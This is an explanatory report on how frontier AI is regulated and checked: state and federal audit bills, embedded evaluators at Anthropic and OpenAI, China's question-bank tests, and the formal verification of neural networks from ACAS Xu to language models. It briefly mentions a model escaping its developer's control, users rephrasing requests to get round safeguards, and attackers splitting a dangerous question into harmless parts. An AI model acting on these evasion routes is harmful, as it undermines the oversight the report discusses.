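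Yet they also conclude that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. The state still has to settle how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports. The study's conclusion is thus closer to the critics' than its title suggests, since a power to verify is of limited use without people and methods to do the verifying. (Some of the writers have since changed jobs. One now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, and another at Anthropic, which has to write them.)

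California has begun to regulate the organizations and people who check AI systems. In September 2026 Newsom signed Senate Bill 813, which sets criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", and Assembly Bill 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Xinhua reports that the register must open by 1 January 2029, after which unregistered people may not carry out the audits it covers. Both laws define such an audit as an assessment of the "internal controls, processes or systems" needed to comply with state law, which makes it a process audit. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills, arguing that California was creating its own auditing regime before national and international standards had matured.

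AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the lighter approach, arguing that regulation should start with compulsory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a strong argument against a statute that prescribes particular tests, but a weaker one against letting officials examine models, since that power would not become outdated in the same way. New York's office can write rules requiring further reports and publications, but the Act does not expressly empower it to examine a model or order an outside audit.

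### The federal bills

The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would add compulsory audits. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish and follow a framework, much as in California. The very largest developers would also have to hire independent verification organisations, licensed by the Commerce Department, to continually assess their governance, monitoring and mitigation.

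The key phrase in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under an earlier discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a licensed auditor would check that the developer had complied with the law and assess whether its framework, policies and mitigation were adequate for "achieving" those levels. This goes further than SB 53, because an auditor could find a company's plan inadequate even if the company had followed it.

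In October 2026 Politico published a competing draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports the main terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer and its models. The developer could pay them, as long as payment was "not contingent on the evaluations' results". Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

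The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Like California's test, this one sets no numerical probability threshold, since "imminent" has no probability attached.

Hashim (2026) compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The table combines his account with the sponsors' summary, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

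| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Need a federal licence | Register, but need no licence and can certify themselves |
| Blocking a model | The government issues an emergency order, which the developer can challenge | The government must first persuade a federal court |
| Burden in a dispute | On the government | On the government, and the court gives no deference to it or to the evaluators |
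| Later standards | The Commerce Department can write rules on frameworks and verifiers | The department can't set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe |
| State laws on frontier AI | Largely overridden | Largely overridden, with further limits on state legislatures and courts |

Hashim criticizes the draft but credits it with better provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research. He quotes a lawyer, Charlie Bullock, who expects unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Anthropic told Politico that these were "sensible policies" it had advocated since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it.

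The row on later standards matters most for formal verification. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials might eventually require proof for a component whose properties engineers know how to verify, if their power to set minimum requirements for frameworks allows such a rule. Under Anthropic's draft, Congress would have to pass another law to impose that requirement.

Neither would produce good evidence just by requiring audits. In a critique of a similar federal plan from OpenAI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the plan's evaluations and third-party audits depend on methods that "do not yet exist". A licence can show that an auditor is independent and competent, but the auditor would still need a way to measure catastrophic risk.

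Neither proposal is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July. None of the AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced. That includes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, which would set up standardised and classified testing of AI systems at the Energy Department.

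### Evaluators inside the companies

Two developers have given outsiders internal access without a law requiring it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

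OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Access like this addresses part of the complaint about SB 53. Someone with an employee's view may be able to see tests that went badly, or learn that a deadline shortened an evaluation, which a published summary can leave out. But the comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's authority, because bank examiners have the state's legal powers, while METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it. OpenAI's assessors also work within limits that the company helped to set. Even an evaluator with full access could only test and review, since nobody can yet prove that a large language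 model will never help with a weapon.

### China's thousand questions

China's rules include a type of numerical requirement that the American and European texts lack. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company whose public service could influence opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. The assessment is based on a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which replaced a technical document called TC260-003 in November 2025. The "T" marks the standard as recommended, but companies cannot easily ignore it because officials use it in the filing process.

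The company writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The assessor, who may be the company or an outside firm, draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. A second test uses questions that the model ought to refuse. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more, and no more than 5% of a similar sample of harmless questions. A company can't lawfully offer the service to the public unless it completes the filing.

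This measures the average quite well. Suppose the 1,000 questions are a random sample from a much larger set of similar ones. A model that answers 88% of the larger set acceptably has about a 3% chance of reaching the pass mark, while one that answers 92% acceptably has about a 99% chance.

However, the average can hide failure on a single risk. For some of the 31 risks, the bank needs only 20 questions, or 1% of the minimum total. A model that failed all of them would lose about one percentage point and could still pass comfortably. A sample of half the bank would include about ten of those questions, and even if all ten answers were acceptable, the failure rate for that risk could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

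The sample is also drawn from a bank of questions that the company wrote itself. The company can train its model on those questions or close variants, and a user trying to get round the safeguards will phrase a request differently. The result therefore gives no bound on failures under attack.

The 90% threshold also reflects the standard's main concerns, which include content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, breaches of commercial rules and infringements of personal rights. Officials may tolerate some bad answers in these areas. If a regulator applied the same threshold to requests for help with a nerve agent, it would be accepting up to 100 useful answers in every 1,000 attempts.

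Still, Chinese officials can check a company's result by drawing another 1,000 questions, running the test again and comparing the two percentages. California officials have no equivalent figure for checking a framework, because each developer chooses its own thresholds and how to measure against them.

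## Verifying a small neural network: the ACAS Xu case

None of the laws described so far requires a proof about a neural network, but researchers have been producing such proofs for about a decade. The networks they have studied most belong to ACAS Xu, an Airborne Collision Avoidance System for unmanned aircraft. A prototype of the system uses 45 small networks to choose a turn when another aircraft comes near. Verification tools can now answer every standard question about these networks, often within seconds. However, answering all of those questions doesn't show that two aircraft will stay apart, and the same tools do much worse on some networks only a few times larger.

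### One property of ACAS Xu

Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns five scores, one for each possible advisory: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. It chooses which of the 45 networks to use based on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

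Each network has 300 units between its inputs and its scores, arranged in six layers of 50. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights, sums the results, and adds a constant. It then applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU) function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU therefore works like a switch that is either on or off. Each network has 13,305 parameters, counting all the weights and constants.

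Guy Katz and colleagues set out ten properties that these networks should have in *Reluplex* (2017). The third concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. In that situation, the network should not choose "clear of conflict". As a formula, the property is that for every input with

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

the scores satisfy

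s_COC > min(s_WL, s_WR, s_SL, s_SR).

Here ρ is the distance in feet, θ is the direction of the intruder and ψ is its heading relative to the aircraft's own. Both angles are in radians, so a ψ of 3.14 means the two are flying head-on. The speeds v_own and v_int are in feet per second. The second line means that at least one of the four turns has a lower score than "clear of conflict" (COC).

At these speeds the two aircraft together cover 1,800 feet in less than a second. Proving the property therefore rules out an absurd answer, but it doesn't show that the system gives good advice early enough.

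The five ranges form a box that contains infinitely many inputs. A counterexample would be an input in the box for which "clear of conflict" has or ties for the lowest score.

### Bounds and splits

A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show how this works. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The task is to prove that y is never greater than 1. (This is true, because y is just x without its sign.)

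The simplest method, interval bound propagation, sends a whole range through the network instead of a single number. If x lies between −1 and 1, so does −x. Each ReLU turns the negative part of its range into zero, so each output lies between 0 and 1, and their sum, y, lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. y could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time, but the intervals do not record that both ReLUs depend on the same x.

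Splitting the range at 0 solves the problem. If x is at least 0, the first ReLU returns x and the second returns 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is below 0, the first returns 0 and the second returns −x, so y = −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so y is never more than 1.

In branch and bound, the verifier calculates bounds for the whole region and stops if they prove the property. Otherwise it splits the region, or fixes one ReLU as on or off, and calculates new bounds for each part. It continues until it has proved the property for every part or found a counterexample in one of them. The ACAS Xu property can hold for different reasons in different parts of the region, because a left turn may beat "clear of conflict" in one part and a right turn in another.

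Better bounds mean fewer splits. The leading verifiers use sloping lines instead of fixed limits. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2. Applied to both ReLUs in the example, this gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1,

which proves the property without any split, because the x cancels out. It doesn't always work so well. The formula ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) has a true maximum of 0.5 on the same range, but the best lines of this kind only show that it is at most 0.75. One split, at x = 0.5, closes the gap.

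Results from the 2026 verification contest show how much splitting adds on real networks. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant that uses sloping bounds and never splits, proved 54 of the 139 ACAS Xu properties that hold. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bounds of the same family with branch and bound and proved all 139.

Splitting can double the number of cases for each undecided ReLU, so ten give up to 1,024 cases and 300 give up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In practice, many ReLUs stay on or stay off throughout a small region, and good bounds eliminate most branches early, but this depends on the network. Ladner and colleagues describe ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network to have more undecided ReLUs while computing the same function. On 120 problems that included such networks, the two best tools solved all of them, but PyRAT, which came third overall, solved 94.

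A verifier can split the inputs instead of the ReLUs. Halving all five input ranges in an ACAS Xu property produces 32 smaller boxes, which is manageable. A small colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, so halving every range would produce more than 10⁹²⁴ boxes. PyRAT's developers therefore split inputs for small problems and ReLUs for larger networks.

### The 2017 result and the worst case

Reluplex, the tool that gave Katz and colleagues' paper its name, extends a standard method for solving linear equations and inequalities. That method handles weighted sums easily but has no natural way to represent a ReLU's switch between two cases. A solver can treat each ReLU as an either-or condition, but *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that the number of possibilities to explore then quickly grows exponentially. Reluplex instead solves the weighted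 sums first, adjusts the ReLU values that don't fit, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when it has to. According to *DeepSafe* (2017), this often lets it ignore many of the ReLUs.

With this method, Katz and colleagues could verify networks about ten times larger than earlier techniques could handle, and they proved several of the ACAS Xu properties. Running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

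They also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. One of the contest's problem sets shows why this is so hard. It is based on 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester turns each list into a ReLU network with one input per value. The list has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 while keeping the second at or below 0. A fast method for verifying every ReLU network would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, along with the thousands of other problems that computer scientists can translate into it.

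This result rules out a method that runs in polynomial time on every network only if P and NP are different, which nobody has proved. It doesn't show that verification must take exponential time, since the exponential growth described above comes from splitting into cases. The result also concerns the worst case, and the networks engineers want to verify may be much easier.

NP-completeness points to a practical difference between a counterexample and a proof. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, whereas a proof may consist of millions of cases. An outsider who finds a failure can easily demonstrate it to a regulator, but a company that claims to have a proof has to supply something much longer or ask the regulator to trust its tool.

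### What the best tools can do now

The yearly contest, VNN-COMP, has run since 2020. Research groups submit verifiers and propose sets of problems, and the organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Each set has a total time limit, usually about six hours. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and "unknown" scores zero, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if it is right more than 93.75% of the time. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each set receives 100.

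α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, won in both 2025 and 2026. In the main part of the 2026 contest it answered 3,164 of 3,373 questions, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, answered 3,108 with no known errors. Its two developers at Stony Brook University had an AI coding assistant, Claude Code, write it over two months. A clean record doesn't prove that the tool is sound, but it suggests that building a competitive verifier no longer takes years of programming.

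The ACAS Xu set contains 186 questions, because four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each. Three tools solved all of them in 2026, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in 47. The time limit was 116 seconds per question, but the tools often finished much sooner. PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds on each of the first 45 questions and proved the property every time. Faster hardware explains part of the improvement since 2017.

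Each of the 47 counterexamples is an input for which one network's scores break a rule at one moment. These are not collisions, and the next advisory may correct the mistake. Each of the 139 proofs covers only its own property. The 2026 contest added 50 questions about whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, meaning that an output moves in a consistent direction as an input increases. The tools found counterexamples for all 50.

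The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on ACAS Xu and on four sets of image classifiers. Many of the questions change from year to year, so small differences between the two contests don't measure progress.

| Networks | Parameters | Numbers per input | Answered in 2025 | Answered in 2026 | Proofs in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 | 139 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 | 123 of 200 | 123 |
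| Traffic-sign readers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 43 of 45 | 36 of 45 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 photo classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 | 160 of 200 | 127 |
| VGGNet16 photo classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 18 |

### Why the number of parameters misleads

VGGNet16 is by far the largest network in the contest, where the smallest have only a few hundred parameters. It is about 2,000 times larger than the vision transformers, but α,β-CROWN solved every verification problem for it and only about three-fifths of those for the transformers.

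Part of the reason is the kind of calculation involved. A ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so splitting it once makes the bounds exact. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, also use curved functions and multiply calculated values together. Splitting a curve only produces shorter curves, so the bounds get tighter but never become exact. Because of this difficulty, the networks in the transformer set have only two or three layers. They classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Even the smallest commercial language models are thousands of times larger.

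The score on this set also understates what the tools can do. Its designers removed images for which a simple method could prove robustness and those for which an attack succeeded, so the remaining questions were harder than average.

The questions matter even more than the type of network. Each question about VGGNet16 concerns local robustness around one photograph, and some allow only a single pixel to change. The 18 proofs therefore cover only images close to those 18 photographs.

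The changes these proofs cover can be extremely small. In the transformer set, each colour value may change by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. A person would struggle to tell the resulting images apart, but there are about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ of them around each original, far too many to test. Another set, MetaRoom, tests whether a network still recognises an object after a robot's camera moves by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees, which is less than a real robot's camera shakes. α,β-CROWN resolved 99 of the 100 cases and proved the property in 93.

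Verifiers can prove properties over much wider ranges when the network has few inputs. The cersyve set contains controllers with two to six inputs and 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Its questions cover every state within the controller's working range, rather than only the inputs near one example. Three tools answered all 12 questions, with six proofs and six counterexamples. A proof like this about a tiny controller may be more useful to a regulator than all the proofs about VGGNet16.

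The number of questions answered can also mislead, because it includes counterexamples. A tool could answer all 45 traffic-sign questions by showing that every network was fragile. In the contest, α,β-CROWN found 36 ways to make the networks misread a sign, and no tool proved any of the 45 properties.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. One of the classifiers in the 2026 contest was trained to be robust to changes of up to 8/255 in each colour value. It correctly classifies 57% of ordinary test images, and α,β-CROWN could prove both correctness and robustness for 35%. Ordinary classifiers exceed 95% accuracy on the same dataset, but without such proof. A law that required provable robustness at this level would therefore make the product less accurate in normal use, and someone would have to decide whether the robustness justified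 the lost accuracy.

### Correct answers without proofs

The contest usually has no answer key. If one tool reports a proof and another reports a counterexample, the organisers check the counterexample. If it is valid, the tool that reported the proof loses points, but a false proof that nobody refutes still counts as correct.

In 2026, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. ACT may use a better method, but the score alone doesn't show whether its proofs are valid. The set's designers had removed images with known attacks, and they acknowledge that the set may therefore not expose unsound tools. On other sets, ACT gave ten results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

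SobolBox runs the network on a well-spread sample of inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs and reports that a property holds if the results suggest so. Its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox nevertheless received credit for 115 "verified" properties of ACAS Xu, none of which was found to be wrong. The evidence for its answers was good, but it came from testing rather than proof. An assessor who finds the word "verified" in a company's technical file would need to ask which kind of tool produced the result.

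### Rounding errors

Because of rounding, the order of a calculation can change its result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 equals 0, because the computer can't store 100,000,001 exactly and drops the 1. Doing the subtraction before adding the 1 gives the correct answer, 1.

In the 2025 contest, Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could produce different outputs on different hardware, so an input that violated a property on one machine might satisfy it on another. They therefore scored the contest twice, first accepting only exact violations and then allowing a tolerance of one millionth.

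Under the exact rule, a tool called NNV came first on the CIFAR-100 set with 190 proofs. With the tolerance, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong, and NNV's score on the set fell from 100 to zero. Another set consisted entirely of false properties with hidden counterexamples, so any reported proof had to be a mistake. Two tools still received points for 30 such proofs under the exact rule, whereas the tolerant rule penalised all 30.

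Ladner and colleagues tried a compromise in 2026. A counterexample must lie exactly within the permitted inputs, and the organisers check it using a fixed version of standard software. If the counterexample breaks the property only when they allow a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it still receives points, but the result doesn't count against a tool that reported a proof. The organisers admit that these rules make borderline cases reproducible but don't establish which answer is right on other machines.

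The problem also affects the verifiers, which do their own calculations with limited precision. *DeepSafe* describes Reluplex as sound and complete, which is true of the algorithm. But the program uses the same rounded arithmetic, which *Reluplex* lists among the details that made it fast enough. A verifier can compensate by always rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. PyRAT's developers claim this kind of soundness on ordinary processors, but not on the graphics chips that make large problems feasible.

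Another remedy is a safety margin. In the two-ReLU example, the proof that y is at most 1 has no margin, so an error in the last decimal place could break it. A proof that y stays below 1.01 would still hold with any error smaller than 0.01. A regulator could require a margin larger than the greatest possible rounding error on the relevant chip. The company would also have to prove a limit on that error, because Szász and colleagues' deceptive networks show that a tiny difference in arithmetic can change the answer completely.

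### The network in a moving aircraft

All the results so far concern a single calculation, in which the network turns one set of inputs into scores. On an aircraft, the network's advice changes the flight path, which changes the next set of inputs. Engineers call this a closed loop, and proving that it stays safe requires a model of the aircraft as well as the network.

A separate yearly competition, ARCH-COMP, covers such systems. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 problems involving cars, drones, pendulums and spacecraft (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, 2026). The tools calculate, one time step after another, all the states that a system could reach from a set of starting points. One tool, CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, proved the required property in 14 of its 23 cases, found violations in seven and left two undecided. CORA took about three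 seconds to prove that a car whose cruise control used a small neural network would keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front braked.

Longer periods are harder to verify because each step starts from the previous step's bounds, so any looseness accumulates. In a 40-second spacecraft docking problem, simulated flights looked stable, but CORA's bounds grew until they were useless. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, CORA succeeded only after the team cut the range of each of the four starting values to 40% of its intended width. The proof therefore covers about 2.6% of the original starting points, although the results table marks the problem as verified, with an asterisk.

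Training for robustness also made verification faster here. CORA verified two networks that steered the same simulated robot around an obstacle. It took 412 seconds to verify the network with standard training and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained for robustness.

One of the 12 problems, VerticalCAS, is closely related to ACAS Xu. It uses nine networks, each with three inputs and 100 ReLUs, to generate a climb or descend advisory for the pilot every second. The aircraft starts between 129 and 133 feet above an intruder and is descending towards it. The property requires the vertical distance to stay above 100 feet at each of the next ten one-second steps, whichever permitted accelerations the pilot chooses. CORA checked two fixed strategies rather than every possible sequence of choices. If the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, the property holds for initial descent rates of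 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second but fails at 25.5 and 28.5. If the pilot always picks the worst acceleration, it holds only at 19.5.

The network can't be responsible for all of these failures. The strongest climb the model permits is about 10.7 feet per second squared. An aircraft that starts 133 feet above the intruder and is sinking at 28.5 feet per second would be only about 97 feet above it after two seconds, even if the pilot pulled up this hard from the start. Descending instead would break the limit within the first second, so no advice could satisfy the property from that position.

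The property is also stricter than needed to prevent a near mid-air collision, which Sasaki and colleagues define as less than 100 feet of vertical and less than 500 feet of horizontal separation at the same time. In this problem the aircraft remain horizontally separated for 25 seconds, but the property covers only the first 10. A violation therefore means that the aircraft came within 100 feet of each other's altitude at least 15 seconds before they could meet. The counterexamples are mathematically correct, but an engineer would still have to decide whether to change the network, the starting conditions or the property.

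## What can be proved about a language model

Verifiers can settle every standard question about the ACAS Xu networks, but nobody has proved that a commercial language model never gives dangerous advice. One reason is that language models are large, and the bounds a verifier calculates get looser with every layer of the network. Another is that nobody has defined dangerous advice precisely enough for a verifier to use. It is also unclear whether any algorithm could decide such a property in general for agents, which use tools and keep notes. Better verifiers may eventually handle larger models, but someone would still have to define dangerous advice.

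A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and returns a probability for each possible next token. Software usually picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. One prompt can therefore lead to many answers, so claims about a language model often concern the probability of an answer.

### Why the bounds get loose

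The multiplications that make transformers hard to verify mostly occur in attention, the step that determines how much each token influences the others. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) explains how a verifier replaces the curved surface of a product q × k with flat planes above and below it. If q and k both lie between −1 and 1, the planes q − k + 1 and k − q + 1 are both valid upper bounds. When q is 1 and k is −1, k − q + 1 gives the true product, −1, but q − k + 1 gives 3. When q and k are both 0, each plane gives 1 instead of 0. A single attention score adds up dozens of such products, along with their errors.

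Liu and colleagues' tool combines the two planes and produced tighter bounds on most of its 1,400 test problems. The ten models tested were small ones that classify the opinion in a text as positive or negative. The researchers describe transformer verification as "at a very early stage" even for these models.

Depth makes the problem worse. Suppose each layer of a 12-layer network can at most double an error in its input, and the verifier's approximations add 0.01 at each layer. The bound on the total error is then 0.01 × (2¹² − 1), or about 41.

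In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied the auxiliary networks that researchers use to translate a model's internal activity into labelled features, such as "cultivating a pathogen". They used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. For each layer, they proved a limit on how far the translation could differ from the original when synonyms replaced words in a sentence. They could not carry these limits through the whole model, so they estimated a separate range of inputs for each layer from samples. The proofs could be joined only if each layer's output range fit inside the range assumed for the next, but at layer 6 the assumed range was about five times too small.

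GPT-2 also lacks the robustness that one would want to prove. Swapping one word for a synonym changed its predicted next token in 21% of cases. In those cases, the model is not robust, so no verifier could prove that it is.

### Shorter proofs from a better explanation

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested whether understanding how a network works can shorten a proof about it. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random starting point, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each network had one layer and 8,320 weights, fewer than an ACAS Xu network. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough for a computer to try them all. On average, the networks answered 99.92% of them correctly.

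Gross and colleagues then looked for ways to prove a minimum accuracy with less computation. They found that the networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and then copy the number that gets the most attention. The order of the inputs hardly matters.

This explanation reduces the number of cases to check. For the input 5, 60, 12, 30, the proof needs to consider only inputs made from 60, 30 and 5, and inputs made from 60, 30 and 12. In both cases, 60 is the largest number and 30 comes last. If the network gets all of these right, a general theorem guarantees that it also gets the original right. Shorter proofs reduce the number of cases further by grouping together all the numbers well below the largest and assuming the worst about the group.

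The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies. Each combines a theorem that holds for any weights with a calculation on a particular network's weights, so the same strategy works for all 151 networks. The table shows five of the strategies, with the proved accuracy averaged over the networks.

| Strategy | Approximate operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
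| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers and assume the worst | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared values | 2 million | 34.9% |
| The same as the 70.2% proof, with a cruder approximation of one component | 2 million | 0.0003% |

Two terms in the proof depend on the same number. Without the correction for shared values, the proof minimises them separately, which is the mistake that made the intervals too loose in the two-ReLU example. The correction moves their shared part into one of the terms before minimising.

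Some errors have no structure that a proof can exploit. A hundred random errors of 0.01 typically add up to about 0.1 because most of them cancel out, but in the worst case they add up to 1. A proof must allow for the worst case unless it can show why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that neural networks often have no short explanation for why they cancel. If they are right, a better theorem prover would not solve the problem.

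Their proofs also took a lot of manual work. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which shares an author with the earlier study, describes how to generate such a proof from a crosscoder, a second network that represents the activity in all of a model's layers with one set of features. The researchers tried this on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters. The bounds were informative for single layers of one type, but for the whole model they were too loose to establish any useful level of performance. So far, compact proofs are less useful for certifying products than for grading explanations of networks, which is how *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents them.

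Another option is to replace the network with ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a network that learned to add binary numbers. A program extracted the network's algorithm as Python code, and the researchers used the verification language Dafny to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly. The guarantee covers only the extracted code, not the network itself. Nobody knows of a similarly short, exact algorithm for answering medical questions.

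### A property nobody has written down

Even a perfect verifier would need a rule that sorts every possible text into acceptable and unacceptable. "Does not help anyone build a weapon" is not such a rule, because whether a text helps depends on what the reader already knows and could easily find elsewhere, which can't be determined from the text alone. A paragraph about how a pathogen spreads may be essential to a nurse and useful to an attacker. An attacker can also split a dangerous question into ten harmless-looking ones, so that no single answer breaks the rule.

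Researchers therefore substitute a rule that a computer can evaluate. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) asked a small Llama model which Python packages could help someone hack a neighbour's Wi-Fi. They counted an answer as harmful if it contained any of three software names, including Scapy, a general-purpose networking tool. This rule would count the refusal "I won't explain how to use Scapy for that" as harmful and miss detailed instructions that named only a fourth tool.

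A trained classifier is less crude. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer as toxic if the classifier Detoxify scores it, or any opening part of it, at 0.5 or higher. The paper acknowledges that harmfulness has "no complete formal specification" and that its guarantees are relative to the chosen rule. A proof about this rule establishes how Detoxify would classify an answer, even when that classification is wrong.

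They also point out that benchmarks and red-teaming rely on the same classifiers, so testing has the same weakness. That is a fair defence of the method, but a regulator who read "proved non-toxic" in a technical file could easily take it to mean more than that the Detoxify classifier would rate the output as non-toxic.

Precise rules do exist for narrower properties. For example, two assessors would always agree on the result of one of Wadhwa and colleagues' tests, which is whether an answer contains any of 3,294 email addresses from a public collection of emails from Enron, the energy company.

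### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, from 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. Some critics conclude from this that nobody can ever prove an AI system safe.

The theorem only rules out a single algorithm that works for every program. Engineers can still prove things about particular programs, and a verifier can return "unknown" for the others.

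Rice's theorem is even less relevant to a fixed network with a limit on input length, because such a network has a finite number of inputs. GPT-2 reads at most 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ full-length prompts. If its answers also have a maximum length, an algorithm could in principle list every answer to every prompt and add up the probabilities. The theorem does not rule out this calculation, but the calculation has too many steps for any computer ever to finish.

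In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) worked out the limits of what can be proved about encoders, which are transformers that read a text and classify it, as a spam filter does. They asked whether an algorithm could always determine if some input makes a given encoder answer "yes". A verifier searching for a counterexample has to solve this problem.

| Assumptions about the encoder | Can an algorithm always decide? |
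|---|---|
| Inputs of any length, with precision that is unlimited or grows with the input | No, for some common theoretical designs |
| A limit on input length | Yes, but the problem is at least NP-complete for those designs |
| Inputs of any length, with a fixed number of bits per number | Yes, but the problem is NEXPTIME-hard in general |

Real chips use a fixed number of bits, so the last row is closest to practice. If a problem is NEXPTIME-hard, no method can solve every case of it in polynomial time, even if P = NP. As with ReLU networks, this applies only to the worst case.

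If an agent can read and write unlimited notes and run without a time limit, however, even a fixed model can act as the control unit of a general-purpose computer. No algorithm could then decide every interesting property of every such agent. Real agents have finite storage and budgets, so these properties are decidable in principle, but there are far too many possible states to check. A more practical approach is to put a barrier around the agent and prove that the barrier holds whatever the model does.

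### Changing a few words

Some researchers have proved that small changes to a text cannot change the label a classifier gives it. Liu and colleagues prove this for one sentence at a time. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, and each proof guarantees that the label stays the same if the chosen words' numbers change by no more than a set distance. The proof covers replacing a word with a synonym only if the synonym's numbers are within that distance of the original word's.

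Randomised smoothing works with much larger models because it uses only their outputs. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) adopts it for this reason. One version makes many copies of a text, hides most of the words in each at random and takes a majority vote of the model's answers.

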